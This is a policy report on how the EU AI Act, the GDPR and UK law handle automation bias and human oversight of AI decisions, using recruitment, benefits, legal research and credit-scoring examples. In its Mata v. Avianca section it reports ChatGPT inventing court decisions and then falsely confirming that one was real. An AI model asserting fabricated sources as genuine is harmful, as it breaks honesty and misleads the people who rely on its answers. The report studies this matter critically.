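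The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, keeps the registration requirement but requires providers to submit less information. Its recitals describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

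If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties. An employer using an exempt tool does not have to assign trained overseers or monitor the tool under Article 26. This makes a mistaken classification harder to discover, because the best evidence of over-reliance would come from the workplace, where the high-risk rules no longer require anyone to look for it.

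### When a supporting tool steers the decision

Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to "support" a human decision can still steer it, because people may rely on it too much. Their example is condition (c), which allows a system to influence a completed human assessment if there is proper human review. The Act does not define the reviewer's responsibilities or set a standard for checking that a proper review took place. Article 14's clause on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover systems exempted under condition (c).

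For example, officials at a hypothetical benefits office have decided 100 claims, 92 of them correctly. Software compares the decisions with the office's past practice and flags 20 as unusual, without recommending anything. The 20 are the 8 mistakes and 12 correct decisions about people with uncommon circumstances. The officials review the flagged files and reverse 17 decisions, which corrects all 8 mistakes but makes 9 correct decisions wrong. The office now has 91 correct decisions, one fewer than before.

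On paper, this software only detects deviations, and a person reviews every flag. Whether that review is proper depends on how carefully the officials reread the files. The provider has to classify the system before selling it and at that stage can only state its intentions or predict what officials will do.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring the self-assessment to refer explicitly to Article 14(4)(b). A provider could then claim the exemption only after checking its system against the Act's safeguard on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier say that whether this would be enough is an open empirical question. A provider could probably satisfy such a rule with a sentence about warning staff. The rule would be more useful if the provider also had to test the tool with officials and report how many correct decisions those officials reversed after a mistaken flag.

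The draft guidelines, published ten months after the paper, address part of the objection. The European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, though it can help show that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. But a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". For example, a tool for scoring job applicants remains high-risk even if its manual says that a recruiter must approve each score.

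Under the draft, a "proper" review for condition (c) must also be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider the elements of the original assessment alongside the software's result. The software should flag each discrepancy and give information about it. Officials who reversed a decision after a glance at the flag would not meet this standard. However, the draft still does not require the provider's assessment to discuss automation bias, so it does not adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's remedy.

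Some of the tools that the draft would exempt could also cause over-reliance. One such tool compares a judge's draft judgment with the case file and lists factual questions that the judgment does not address. It could qualify for the exemption because it does not suggest answers. But if it overlooks a question, the judge may conclude from an empty list that nothing is missing. The breast-screening readers made a similar error of omission.

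### When a general chatbot counts as high-risk

A general chatbot can draft a birthday speech or rank job applicants, so its classification depends on the uses its provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and other documents. Under the draft's chapter on general principles, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended, and the chatbot as high-risk, if the provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude those uses. This would apply particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

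Suppose the hospital's recruiter pastes 400 applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. If the chatbot company advertises it for "any office task" and never excludes recruitment, the chatbot would be a high-risk system under the draft, and the company would have to design it for human oversight. Banning recruitment in the terms of service would not exempt the company if its advertisements showed a manager using the chatbot to screen CVs.

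If all the company's materials clearly exclude recruitment, the chatbot would not be high-risk on this ground. But the hospital may become the provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. As provider, it would have to meet duties written for software developers, including those on risk management and design. If the chatbot company had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, the amended Article 25 would not require it to hand over documentation or help the hospital comply.

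The draft's approach is sensible where a company profits from a high-risk use that it pretends not to intend. It is more debatable where the company says nothing about such a use, because the Act defines intended purpose in terms of a "specific context and conditions of use". A company could argue in court that a chatbot advertised for everything has no specific purpose. If the Commission keeps its approach, companies would most likely respond by writing clearer exclusions, which would leave more of the responsibility with employers such as the hospital.

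### The rules for everyday chatbots

Many everyday uses, such as helping someone understand a pension or plan a divorce, would remain outside the Act's high-risk list regardless of how the final guidelines treat general chatbots. The Act bans manipulative and deceptive techniques in certain circumstances, but a chatbot can give a wrong answer without using them. The other rules for chatbots and the models behind them mainly concern disclosure, documentation and large-scale risks.

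Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to do so, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Deployers must disclose deepfakes and label some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

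Article 50 does not mention over-reliance or automation bias. The Commission published its final guidelines on this article on 12 November 2026, separately from the classification guidelines. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the article is meant "to reduce the risks of impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud". The law firm points out that a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who stands behind it.

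Disclosure may help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human expert, but it does little for people who already know they are using AI, as Shaw and Nave's participants did. An AI label also did not protect the doctors in the experiment that Sánchez describes.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies use to build chatbots and other products. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also tell companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. A software company could use that information to warn recruiters about likely mistakes, but the rules do not require the model's provider to give it to people reading a chatbot's answers, and they do not mention over-reliance either.

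Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from those models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can do this. Its safety chapter specifies four risks to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
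- harmful manipulation.

Over-reliance is not among the four systemic risks listed in the Code. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and a user can over-rely on an answer that nobody designed to mislead. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, and the Code leaves each provider to decide whether millions of people accepting the same wrong advice is one.

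The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8 of the Code, under which a provider must make specific people inside the company responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The provider must also give them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. These measures could improve the provider's decisions about its models, but they do not require it to study how users respond to wrong answers.

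The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers staff who use a chatbot at work, but not people who use one privately, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers.

### The judge and the lawyer

In legal research, the Act's protection depends on who is using the tool. Suppose a judge and a lawyer each enter the facts of a dispute into software that finds precedents and suggests how they apply. Either could accept a precedent that does not exist or does not support the argument.

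The Act lists systems intended to help a court research and interpret the law or apply it to facts. Under the draft, software that selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case is high-risk if its provider intends it for judges, but not if it is intended for the parties' lawyers, because they do not act on a court's behalf. Similarly, the European Commission says a tool intended for a court-appointed expert can be high-risk, while the same tool intended only for an expert hired by one party is not.

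Even some research tools for judges are not high-risk. A keyword search is outside the category, and the draft would exempt a public case-law database that answers questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. But elsewhere it treats a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text as likely to be high-risk. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because any summary has to select what matters. A judge who trusts a wrong summary has over-relied on it whether or not the software is high-risk.

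The best-known case of a lawyer over-relying on AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline in the United States. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a court filing, which cited decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. After the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the invented decisions after others questioned them.

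The lawyer told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could make up cases. He tried to check, but he asked the system that had made the mistake, as some participants did in Liu and colleagues' study of chatbot use. Looking up the citation in a legal database would have exposed the error.

Such filings have since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 cases, with filings from both lawyers and people representing themselves. The total doesn't measure how often users accept invented citations, because it leaves out those they caught before filing and those nobody noticed.

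If a lawyer in an EU country did the same with a chatbot that was not high-risk, the Act would not require anyone to make the lawyer aware of automation bias. The law firm would have a general duty to support AI literacy, and the chatbot's provider would have transparency duties, but the Act would not require either of them to ensure that the lawyer checked the citations.

There is a reasonable case for treating the judge's software more strictly. A judge's decision binds the parties, whereas the other side can challenge a lawyer's filing and the judge can reject it. A court can also punish the lawyer, as it did in *Mata*. But these checks depend on someone noticing the mistake. The airline had lawyers who could search for the missing cases, while a tenant without a lawyer might have assumed they were real.

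## Can a duty to keep people aware of automation bias be enforced, and does awareness work?

Authorities can probably enforce the duty as a requirement on how companies design, document and test their systems. They will find it much harder to prove that a particular recruiter was unaware of automation bias, or that the bias caused a particular decision. Awareness also seems to be a weak remedy by itself. Some warnings and training have made people check more, but even well-trained people do noticeably worse when the advice is wrong.

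### The bias arises with the deployer, but the duty falls on the provider

The recruiter at the hospital over-relies on the ranking, but the only article in the AI Act that mentions automation bias places its duty on the software company. Laux and Ruschemeier begin their legal analysis with this mismatch. They attribute it to the European approach to product safety, which focuses on whoever supplies the product.

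The hospital, however, controls many of the causes of automation bias, such as the recruiter's workload, so Laux and Ruschemeier read its duties more broadly than the Act's wording. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign competent, trained and supported overseers but doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 clarifies what competence and training are required, and that the hospital must therefore also make its recruiters aware of the bias, as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, but a court could disagree.

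Even on this reading, awareness is an odd target. If the hospital halves the number of applications the recruiter must review in an afternoon, she will probably over-rely on the AI less, though she may be no more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for concentrating on awareness when other measures could reduce the bias directly.

### Proving a state of mind

Awareness is a state of mind, and courts regularly judge states of mind, for example when they decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. It is harder to determine what the company has to achieve. The company could argue that it must only enable awareness and isn't responsible for what recruiters notice. A paragraph in the manual might then be enough, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat the duty this way.

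They reject the argument because Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee effectively. They think this requirement is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures made overseers aware of automation bias. Because awareness is meant to reduce the bias, they suggest that if the bias still occurs, this could be evidence that the company or the hospital failed in its duty.

It is sensible to judge a company's awareness measures by whether they work, but it is debatable whether one recruiter's lapse shows that they failed. Article 14 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and it asks for awareness only "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter may ignore an excellent warning, so it would be fairer to judge the company by how typical recruiters behave in a proper test.

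One decision rarely proves automation bias. Suppose a hospital turns down a good nurse whom its software ranked too low. The recruiter may have approved the ranking without thinking, but she may also have misread the application herself, or read it carefully and made a reasonable mistake. An investigator usually needs many decisions to tell these explanations apart, and psychologists normally demonstrate automation bias in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting a workplace's decisions for a lawsuit would probably cost too much.

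A standard test of individual overseers could be cheaper, but no established one exists. The Implicit Association Test is a discouraging precedent. Psychologists use it to look for unconscious social biases, but they still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. A psychologist could review what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. If the recruiter had approved 60 rankings in ten minutes, she could not have read the applications properly. The logs would be strong evidence of careless practice, but they wouldn't establish what she would have decided about this nurse after reading the nurse's application.

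The market surveillance authority has an easier task than the nurse because it does not have to explain one bad decision. It can examine how the company assessed the risk of over-reliance, what tests it ran and what it told the hospital. It can also check whether the hospital gave its recruiters the time specified in the instructions. A company with no evidence about how people use its software would be in a weak position, even if nobody could prove that a particular recruiter was biased.

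### When people dispute the right answer

To prove over-reliance, someone also has to know which output was wrong, and whether an output was unfair can be a matter of opinion. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring example from an earlier paper by Langer, Baum and Schlicker.

A company says its software selects candidates from every group at a rate that is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software picks four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), which is below the company's threshold. By that measure the shortlist is unfair, and an overseer who approves it might be over-relying on the software.

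The employer could still look at the candidates and conclude that the selection was fair. The company's threshold doesn't bind the overseer, whose task is to protect the candidates' rights under EU discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied less on statistics than on the context of each case. The company, the employer and a judge could therefore disagree about whether the overseer had any mistake to catch.

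The figures are also weak evidence of unfairness. If someone drew seven of the 20 names from a hat, women would get three places or fewer half the time. Swapping one man for one woman would reverse the disparity.

The difficulty is even greater for software that advises judges. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to test whether a judgment was correct is through another legal procedure.

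Many errors can be checked against facts, such as whether a nursing licence has expired or whether a cited precedent exists. An authority could begin with these errors, because it can establish over-reliance in such cases without first settling what fairness means.

### The risk of overcorrection

If authorities judge a company only by how often overseers accept wrong output, the company can improve its score by making overseers doubt all output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may encourage companies to do this, for instance by having the software flag its own output as uncertain.

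Suppose the ranking software is wrong about 10 applicants in 100. At first the recruiter corrects three of the mistakes and wrongly overturns two good recommendations, which leaves 91 correct decisions. The company then adds prominent warnings. She now corrects five mistakes but overturns eight good recommendations, which leaves 87. She over-relies on the software in five cases instead of seven, but the hospital makes four more bad decisions than before, some of which may violate applicants' rights.

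Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether the Act's one-sided wording is deliberate. Legislators may prefer occasional human error to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. That position is coherent but easier to defend when the overseer's error costs a company money than when it leaves a patient without a correct diagnosis.

They also raise the possibility that a company could predict how overseers will over- or undercorrect and adjust the software's output in advance to minimise the harm from errors. This would go beyond what Article 14 requires. It would also be hard to reconcile with the overseer's need to interpret the output correctly, since the ranking she sees would be designed to compensate for her behaviour.

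### Experiments on warnings and training

There is some experimental evidence that awareness helps, but only partly. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some participants training on automation bias. It reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the machine didn't flag). A likely reason is that seeing a recommendation reminds people to be careful, and they get no such reminder when the machine misses a problem.

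In *Check the Box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of written information in a recruitment task. Participants checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly if they had read that it could make mistakes, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. Earlier research found that people make fewer errors when researchers actually hold them accountable, which suggests that telling people in a manual that they are responsible is much less effective.

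People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from reading that it can fail. In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to failures of an automated aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more, though the training did not eliminate over-reliance. Payment and feedback had a similar effect on Shaw and Nave's participants. Neither experiment compared these measures with a simple warning.

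The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate". A provider could therefore reasonably include training among its measures, but would have little basis for treating the risk as eliminated.

Much automation bias can remain after training. In the trial of doctors in Pakistan, errors planted in the AI's advice lowered scores even though every doctor had taken a 20-hour course on language models. Since there was no untrained group for comparison, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Few employers are likely to give their recruiters 20 hours of training on a single tool.

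The wording of a warning could matter too. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people who first thought about the limits of human judgment then viewed AI more favourably. The study concerned the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring and measured attitudes, not reliance. Still, the data labellers who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its mistakes. A warning that dwells on the overseer's own biases might therefore make her trust the AI more. Telling her where the software tends to fail seems safer, and it gives her something specific to check.

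### Recruiters and bankers overseeing a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, has tested oversight with people from two of the professions the Act covers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues examined whether overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating.

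The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a sum of money that tripled in value and chose how much of it to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then used the results to build AI systems that predicted who would perform well.

The "generic" systems used the applicants' gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems ignored both characteristics and were less accurate. For hiring, the researchers estimated their accuracy at 84.5%, compared with 91.3% for the generic systems.

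In the summer of 2023, researchers had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each choose between the applicants in 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told the people using the fair system that it would keep them from discriminating on those grounds.

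The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the generic one. Those working alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, so human oversight failed to stop the system's discrimination from affecting the results.

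Yet the professionals did not follow the advice very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Following all the advice would have earned most of them significantly more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

That description fits the low rate of agreement, but it could falsely reassure employers. Advice can change who gets hired even if each recruiter follows it only slightly more often than chance. An employer who saw staff regularly overriding a system might conclude that they were supervising it well, even though the system was still biasing their decisions towards men.

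The experiment also provides some evidence about warnings, though it wasn't designed to test them. Participants followed the generic system no less than the fair one, despite the notice about discrimination. But every user of the generic system received the notice, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without it. The incentives also worked against the notice, because participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well and nothing for being fair.

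Real workplaces can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, recommends both, as well as continuous monitoring of outcomes. Monitoring is probably the most important for discrimination, because a recruiter who compares two applicants at a time cannot see a pattern that appears only across hundreds of decisions.

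### Does requiring human oversight do more harm than good?

A law that relies on human overseers may offer false security if they often fail. Ben Green makes this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Green surveyed oversight policies and concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. Green argues that such policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A government agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

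The public may find that answer convincing. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. If the human's oversight is ineffective, people's trust is misplaced and could harm them.

Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. In the earlier example of the benefits office, officials made slightly worse decisions after reviewing the software's flags. Green would have the office run such a trial before adopting the software, and this result would count against adoption. A rule that only requires a person to review each flag would let the office go ahead.

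There is still a good case for keeping human oversight, because it can catch errors when the overseer has the right skills. In the study of brain scans, very experienced readers did as well with the AI's false alarms as without them. Removing these readers would have removed their ability to dismiss those alarms. People can also notice facts that the system never received, such as a reason for a gap in a nurse's career.

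Another argument for human oversight is that somebody should answer for decisions about people's lives. Corrêa's *Better together* identifies accountability as one of the main links scholars draw between oversight and fairness, because oversight makes a natural person responsible. Laux writes that people also value oversight for reasons other than accuracy, including dignity and human autonomy. A rejected applicant may reasonably want a person to have considered her case, even if software would have made slightly fewer mistakes.

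However, accountability is fair only if the overseer has some control. If the hospital gives its recruiter 36 seconds for each application, making her responsible for the mistakes mainly protects the hospital and the software company.

These arguments support keeping oversight, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands that it works. Keeping oversight is compatible with requiring that evidence. A hospital could keep a recruiter in charge of every decision and still have to show that she catches a useful share of the software's errors. The hospital should not be able to use her presence to justify buying software that would otherwise be too unreliable.

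Laux also looks to institutional design for the solution. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that institutions earn trust by planning for the possibility that officials will fail. His six principles for oversight include collective decisions, accountability and transparency. For recruitment, this could mean that a second person regularly reviews a sample of the recruiter's decisions.

### What technical standards could add

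Technical standards could turn the vague duty into specific steps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have learned about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect the system's errors and override the right outputs.

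A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every item without making oversight effective. Testing measures whether oversight is effective, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. A company would also have to decide whether to repeat the test when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing when the checklist gives no clear answer.

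They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best possible option. The uncertainty could also deter small businesses that can't afford a compliance department from using AI.

Small tests can also mislead. In the earlier invented example, a company planted 20 wrong rankings, and recruiters accepted 12 of them with the old screen and 7 with the redesigned one. Even if the redesign had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. With 100 planted errors and the same proportions, the chance would be less than one in 1,000. A useful standard would therefore have to specify how large a test must be as well as what it should measure. To discourage overcorrection, it should also require companies to count how often overseers reject correct output.

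Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Companies would then have to update their measures as the evidence improved. They regard testing every oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require anything so expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They also acknowledge that industry interests may capture standard-setting.

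A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. These are the two parts of a clause called "Automation bias and human factors", according to the contents list that DIN, Germany's standards body, published with its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Both parts and the next clause begin on page 21, so the two parts together take up less than a page, while the clause on remote biometric identification takes up about two.

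The headings alone do not show whether a provider must observe real users, how many errors overseers may miss, or whether rejecting correct output counts as a failure. But if the final standard requires testing, a provider that follows it could not rely on a warning alone. Other headings in the draft cover overload, training material, and the limits on the risk that a provider may leave for deployers to manage.

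The standard may do less to correct the mismatch between provider and deployer. BSI, the British standards body, says on its page *AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A hospital that buys recruitment software would mostly encounter the standard through the provider's instructions.

The draft has no special legal force yet. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Human oversight was originally part of a broader draft that also dealt with logging and transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in Serbia's standards register, lists a separate project on transparency and human oversight from March 2026. When DIN published the draft on 7 August, its title mentioned only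 human oversight. The German consultation ran until 7 October 2026.

The oversight standard still has to be approved. *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that a related draft on quality management failed to win enough votes and attracted 1,288 comments. If the oversight standard meets similar resistance, providers may have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027 without it. In the meantime, they can use national guidance such as *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which offers practical recommendations until the European standards are ready.

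## How do other laws and regulators treat a person who merely approves a machine's output?

Under EU and UK data protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person formally approved it. For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead considers whether a doctor can review the reasons for the software's advice. The US standards institute NIST lists both relying on generative AI too much and relying on it too little among the technology's risks, but its guidance is voluntary.

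### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an employer could seemingly avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the software suggests.

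Under guidelines on automated decisions from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, an organisation can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee routinely apply the machine's results without any real influence on them. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) then extended Article 22 to a company that claimed to make no decisions. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

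OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. When the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, OQ went to court, and the German court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

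Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, which SCHUFA's software did automatically. To establish that the score significantly affected the loan applicant, it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. Because lenders drew strongly on the score, the CJEU treated SCHUFA's calculation as an automated decision, even though the lender had the final say.

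The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have it.

The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

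### How much influence is too much?

The CJEU set no numerical threshold. In some places it refers to a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and in another to the score's "determining role", which sounds more demanding. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks treated low scores. A lender that could show it often approved people with low scores might therefore get a different result.

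Refusal rates are useful evidence but can mislead. Suppose the hospital's software marks 300 of 400 applicants as unsuitable. One recruiter spends 36 seconds on each of the 300 and rejects 294 (98%). Another spends three minutes reading each application, forms her own view and rejects 290 (97%). Their rates are almost identical, although the second recruiter may have relied very little on the software. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know how they reached their decisions.

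Under the SCHUFA test, a score that settles nearly every application falls under Article 22 whether or not it is accurate. This makes sense for a law that protects people from automated decisions, but it means the test doesn't measure over-reliance in the researchers' sense. An employer could try to look less dependent on its software by overriding some good recommendations, which would make its decisions worse.

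It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies to an employer that runs the software itself. The CJEU stressed the risk of circumvention when three parties are involved, as in OQ's case. A rejected nurse can ask the hospital directly about its ranking, so the gap in protection is smaller. A court could distinguish SCHUFA on that ground, although the CJEU's broad definition of "decision" doesn't require a third party.

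### Why AI Act oversight may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. Those duties concern how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its staff, whereas in SCHUFA the CJEU looked at the whole process of granting a loan and asked what had determined the outcome.

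For example, the hospital could buy software with a clear override button and teach its recruiters about automation bias. If the recruiters then rejected almost everyone the software ranked low, without forming their own view, the hospital might comply with the AI Act but still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. It would then need one of the three exceptions.

The EU's data protection bodies were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, saying that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two views are compatible, because oversight that really influences decisions could satisfy both laws. But the AI Act requires arrangements that make such oversight possible, while Article 22 depends on whether the oversight actually influences the decision.

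Laux and Ruschemeier say that it remains unclear how much human involvement is necessary, and that outsiders can hardly ever prove that a person made a decision. The GDPR helps a little by requiring organisations to be able to show that they follow its data protection principles. So even if outsiders could not prove how a hospital's recruiters used the ranking, the hospital's own lack of evidence would weaken its position.

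The two laws also place responsibility on different parties. The AI Act's clause on automation bias binds the software company, but under the GDPR the hospital is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, without a specific contractual arrangement, the company's duty to design for oversight does not give it a share of that role, because it has no influence over the hospital's processing of applicants' data.

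The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as food delivery couriers. It avoids much of the argument about what "solely" means by providing for human review of decisions that automated systems have either taken or supported. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, uses the directive to show how EU laws depend on one another. She warns that weaker GDPR rules on access or automated decisions could leave platform workers with less evidence, even if the directive stayed the same.

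### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal is in the Digital Omnibus, but in a separate part from the one that has since changed the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critique by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on automated decisions.

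One proposed change would make clear that an organisation can use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. A strict reading of "necessary" would rule out automation in such cases.

This could reduce token approvals. A bank that can lawfully automate its loan decisions has less reason to employ someone just to click "refuse". If the existing safeguards remained, the customer could still ask for human intervention afterwards, and a reviewer who sees only contested cases might have time to examine them properly. But many people never contest a decision, so more mistakes could go unexamined.

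The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) still addressed the contract exception in a recital. A June presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), lists the main simplifications to the GDPR, none of which are to Article 22.

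The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Neither that summary nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes. A recital could still influence how courts read the contract exception. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

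### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The government can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

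Whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now generally permits significant automated decisions. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. If a decision is automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that mistakes a token approval for meaningful involvement could therefore deny applicants these safeguards.

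The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its *Guidance on AI and data protection* before the Act. In it, the ICO says human reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against all the available input data, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. The ICO names automation bias and lack of interpretability as reasons human review can fail. A reviewer who can't understand why the software made a recommendation may have no good basis for disagreeing with it.

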